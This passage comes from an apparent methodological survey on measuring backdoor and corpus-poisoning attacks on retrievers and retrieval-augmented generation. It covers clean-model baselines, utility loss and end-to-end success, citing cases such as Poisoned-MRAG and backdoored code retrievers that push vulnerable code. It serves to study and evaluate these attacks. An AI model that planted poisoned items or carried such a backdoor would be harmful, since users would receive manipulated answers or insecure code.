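Any measure of attack success should be paired with a measure of utility. For example, noHub is the best defence by occupancy, but its recall of 5.5% makes the search engine almost useless.

### The clean model's value as a reference

An unpoisoned encoder sometimes returns the attacker's items too, so an attack's success rate has no meaning without the clean encoder's rate. Long and colleagues made this comparison for Contriever by giving the clean and backdoored retrievers questions with grammatical errors and counting how often a planted passage appeared in the results. The last two columns are calculated.

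| Results counted | Clean Contriever | Backdoored Contriever | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 0.38% | 3.19% | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| First 5 | 1.56% | 8.86% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| First 10 | 3.45% | 15.90% | 12.5 | 4.6 |
| First 25 | 8.86% | 35.54% | 26.7 | 4.0 |

The backdoored retriever's rate for the first five results and the clean retriever's rate for the first 25 are both 8.86%. Without a reference, that number could come from a retriever with a working backdoor or from one with no backdoor.

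As the number of results increases, the difference between the two rates grows and their ratio shrinks, so an author could make the backdoor look stronger by choosing which one to report. Reporting both rates lets readers calculate either.

A random ordering is a poor substitute for the clean model here. In the paper's main experiments, planted passages make up 0.048% of the collection. If the share was the same for Contriever, a random list of 25 passages would contain at least one planted passage about 1.2% of the time. The clean retriever's rate was more than seven times as high, possibly because it matches ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages to some extent even without a backdoor.

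The clean retriever also has to be tested on the attacked queries. In their main experiments, which used a different retriever, Long and colleagues gave the clean model only error-free questions. On SQuAD, the backdoored model returned a planted passage in the first five results for 52.2% of questions with errors and 1.5% of error-free ones. The difference between these rates shows the effect of the errors, but part of that effect would also occur in a clean retriever. Judging by Contriever, that part is probably small.

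In classification, the attack success rate also needs to be compared with the rate before the attack. Qian and colleagues report a success rate of 16.6% on CIFAR10 when a tenth of the participants were malicious and each used a different trigger. Triggered pictures already ended up in the target class 13.0% of the time before the attack, so the increase was only 3.6 percentage points.

For MinRank, the reference is the clean model's MinRank on the same queries and collection. For target similarity and the margin, it is the clean model's value for the same query and targets. Comparing query by query is most informative because an evaluator can then count how many queries changed from miss to hit or from hit to miss. Training varies between runs, so interpreting a small difference also requires several clean models, as with the clean–clean baseline for distances.

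Under corpus poisoning, the collection contains no malicious items before the attack, so the reference value for occupancy is always zero. A more useful reference is the occupancy of the same number of harmless items added in the same way.

Utility should also be compared with a reference. On error-free questions, the share of correct passages found in the first 100 results fell from 81.5% with the clean Contriever to 76.9% with the backdoored one. Long and colleagues describe the two retrievers as comparable, but this loss of 4.6 points is nearly as large as the backdoor's gain of 5.1 points in the first three results.

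### From retrieval to the final output

Many retrieval systems pass their results to a model that writes an answer, so bringing up a malicious item is only part of the attacker's goal. Let $A$ be the event that the final output is the one the attacker wants, and $B$ the event that the retriever returns a malicious item. Then

$$P(A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)+P(\text{not }B)\,P(A\mid\text{not }B)$$

$P(B)$ is the retrieval success rate, and $P(A\mid B)$ is the share of successful retrievals that lead to the attacker's output. The last term covers cases where the attacker's output appears without a successful retrieval.

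Retrieval and generation can both succeed nearly every time in an attack. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that answer questions about pictures using a searchable database. They treat retrieval and generation as separate conditions that a malicious entry has to meet. With five planted image–text pairs in a database of 481,782, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the attacker's answer to 98% of the chosen questions. The rate was 94% when the planted pictures had to match their texts, which makes them harder to spot. Retrieval was also close to perfect, so either the retrieval rate or the rate of attacker's answers would have described the attack well.

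In other systems, much of the attack's effect disappears after retrieval. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) studied a model that designs proteins from written requests. The model retrieves records of known proteins and can use fragments of them in its design. A single planted record appeared in the top 16 results for 58% of templated requests and 97% of free-text requests.

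When the system retrieved the record, the designed sequence changed for 62% of requests. Only 19–21% of sequences contained the protein domain (a functional segment) that the record was meant to introduce, although the paper's introduction gives a maximum of 26%. Multiplying the rates gives the approximate share of all requests affected at each stage, assuming the 62% and the 19–21% apply equally to both kinds of request.

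| Stage | Template requests | Free-text requests |
|---|---|---|
| System retrieves the planted record | 58% | 97% |
| Designed sequence changes | 36% | 60% |
| Sequence contains the inserted domain | 11–12% | 18–20% |

For free-text requests, the success rate could be 97%, about 60% or about 20%, depending on which stage counts as success. The 60% figure is the hardest to interpret because, if a generator makes random choices, its output can change between runs without any attack. The evaluator should therefore also compare two runs on the clean collection.

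Li and colleagues also used the F1 score, which here compares the system's answers with the correct ones, to measure how their attack affected question answering. A lower score means the answers got worse, but they may not have changed in the way the attacker wanted.

| Question set | F1 before the attack | F1 after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 51.8 | 37.0 | 29% |
| 2WikiMQA | 44.5 | 33.3 | 25% |
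| MuSiQue | 23.2 | 7.5 | 68% |

Malicious items appeared in the retrieved results for more than 80% of questions in all three sets, but the relative loss in F1 ranged from 25% to 68%. Retrieval success would not have predicted which set had the largest loss. F1 measures how much the attack damaged correct answers. If the attacker wants a particular false answer, measuring success also requires counting how often that answer appears.

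End-to-end attack rates also need to be compared with the clean system's rate. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, placed a backdoor in a retriever that finds example code for a language model. The attacker's vulnerable code appeared in the first five results in 51.3% of cases, and models such as GPT-4o then produced vulnerable code in more than 40% of the targeted scenarios. Language models sometimes write vulnerable code without any attack, so those cases have to be subtracted before the second figure is divided by the first to estimate how often a successful retrieval leads to vulnerable code. Without that subtraction, the estimate is about four in five.

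The end-to-end rate is closest to the attacker's goal, but it is also the most specific to one system. Dai and colleagues found that changing only the prompt can greatly alter how often the same planted passages lead to the attacker's answer. A low rate may therefore be due to a cautious language model even when the retriever is completely compromised, and replacing that model could restore the attack. Measuring retrieval separately would show that the retriever is compromised.

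### Matching the measure to the question

| Evaluator's question | Measure | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Did attacked inputs move towards the target? | Target similarity | Clean encoder, same inputs |
| How close is the target to entering the first K results? | Margin at K | Clean encoder, same queries |
| Will a user see the target? | Hit@K, with K set to the number of results shown | Clean encoder, same queries |
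| How far down the list is the target on average? | MinRank, reported with Hit@K | Clean encoder, same queries |
| How much of what a language model reads is malicious? | Malicious occupancy | The same number of harmless items |
| Does the final output change as the attacker wants? | End-to-end success rate | Unattacked system |
| Which of CLIP's encoders carries the attack? | Branch swapping | Both encoders clean |
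| Did the attack disturb inputs related to the target? | Semantic Drift Score | Unrelated inputs, and the clean–clean baseline |
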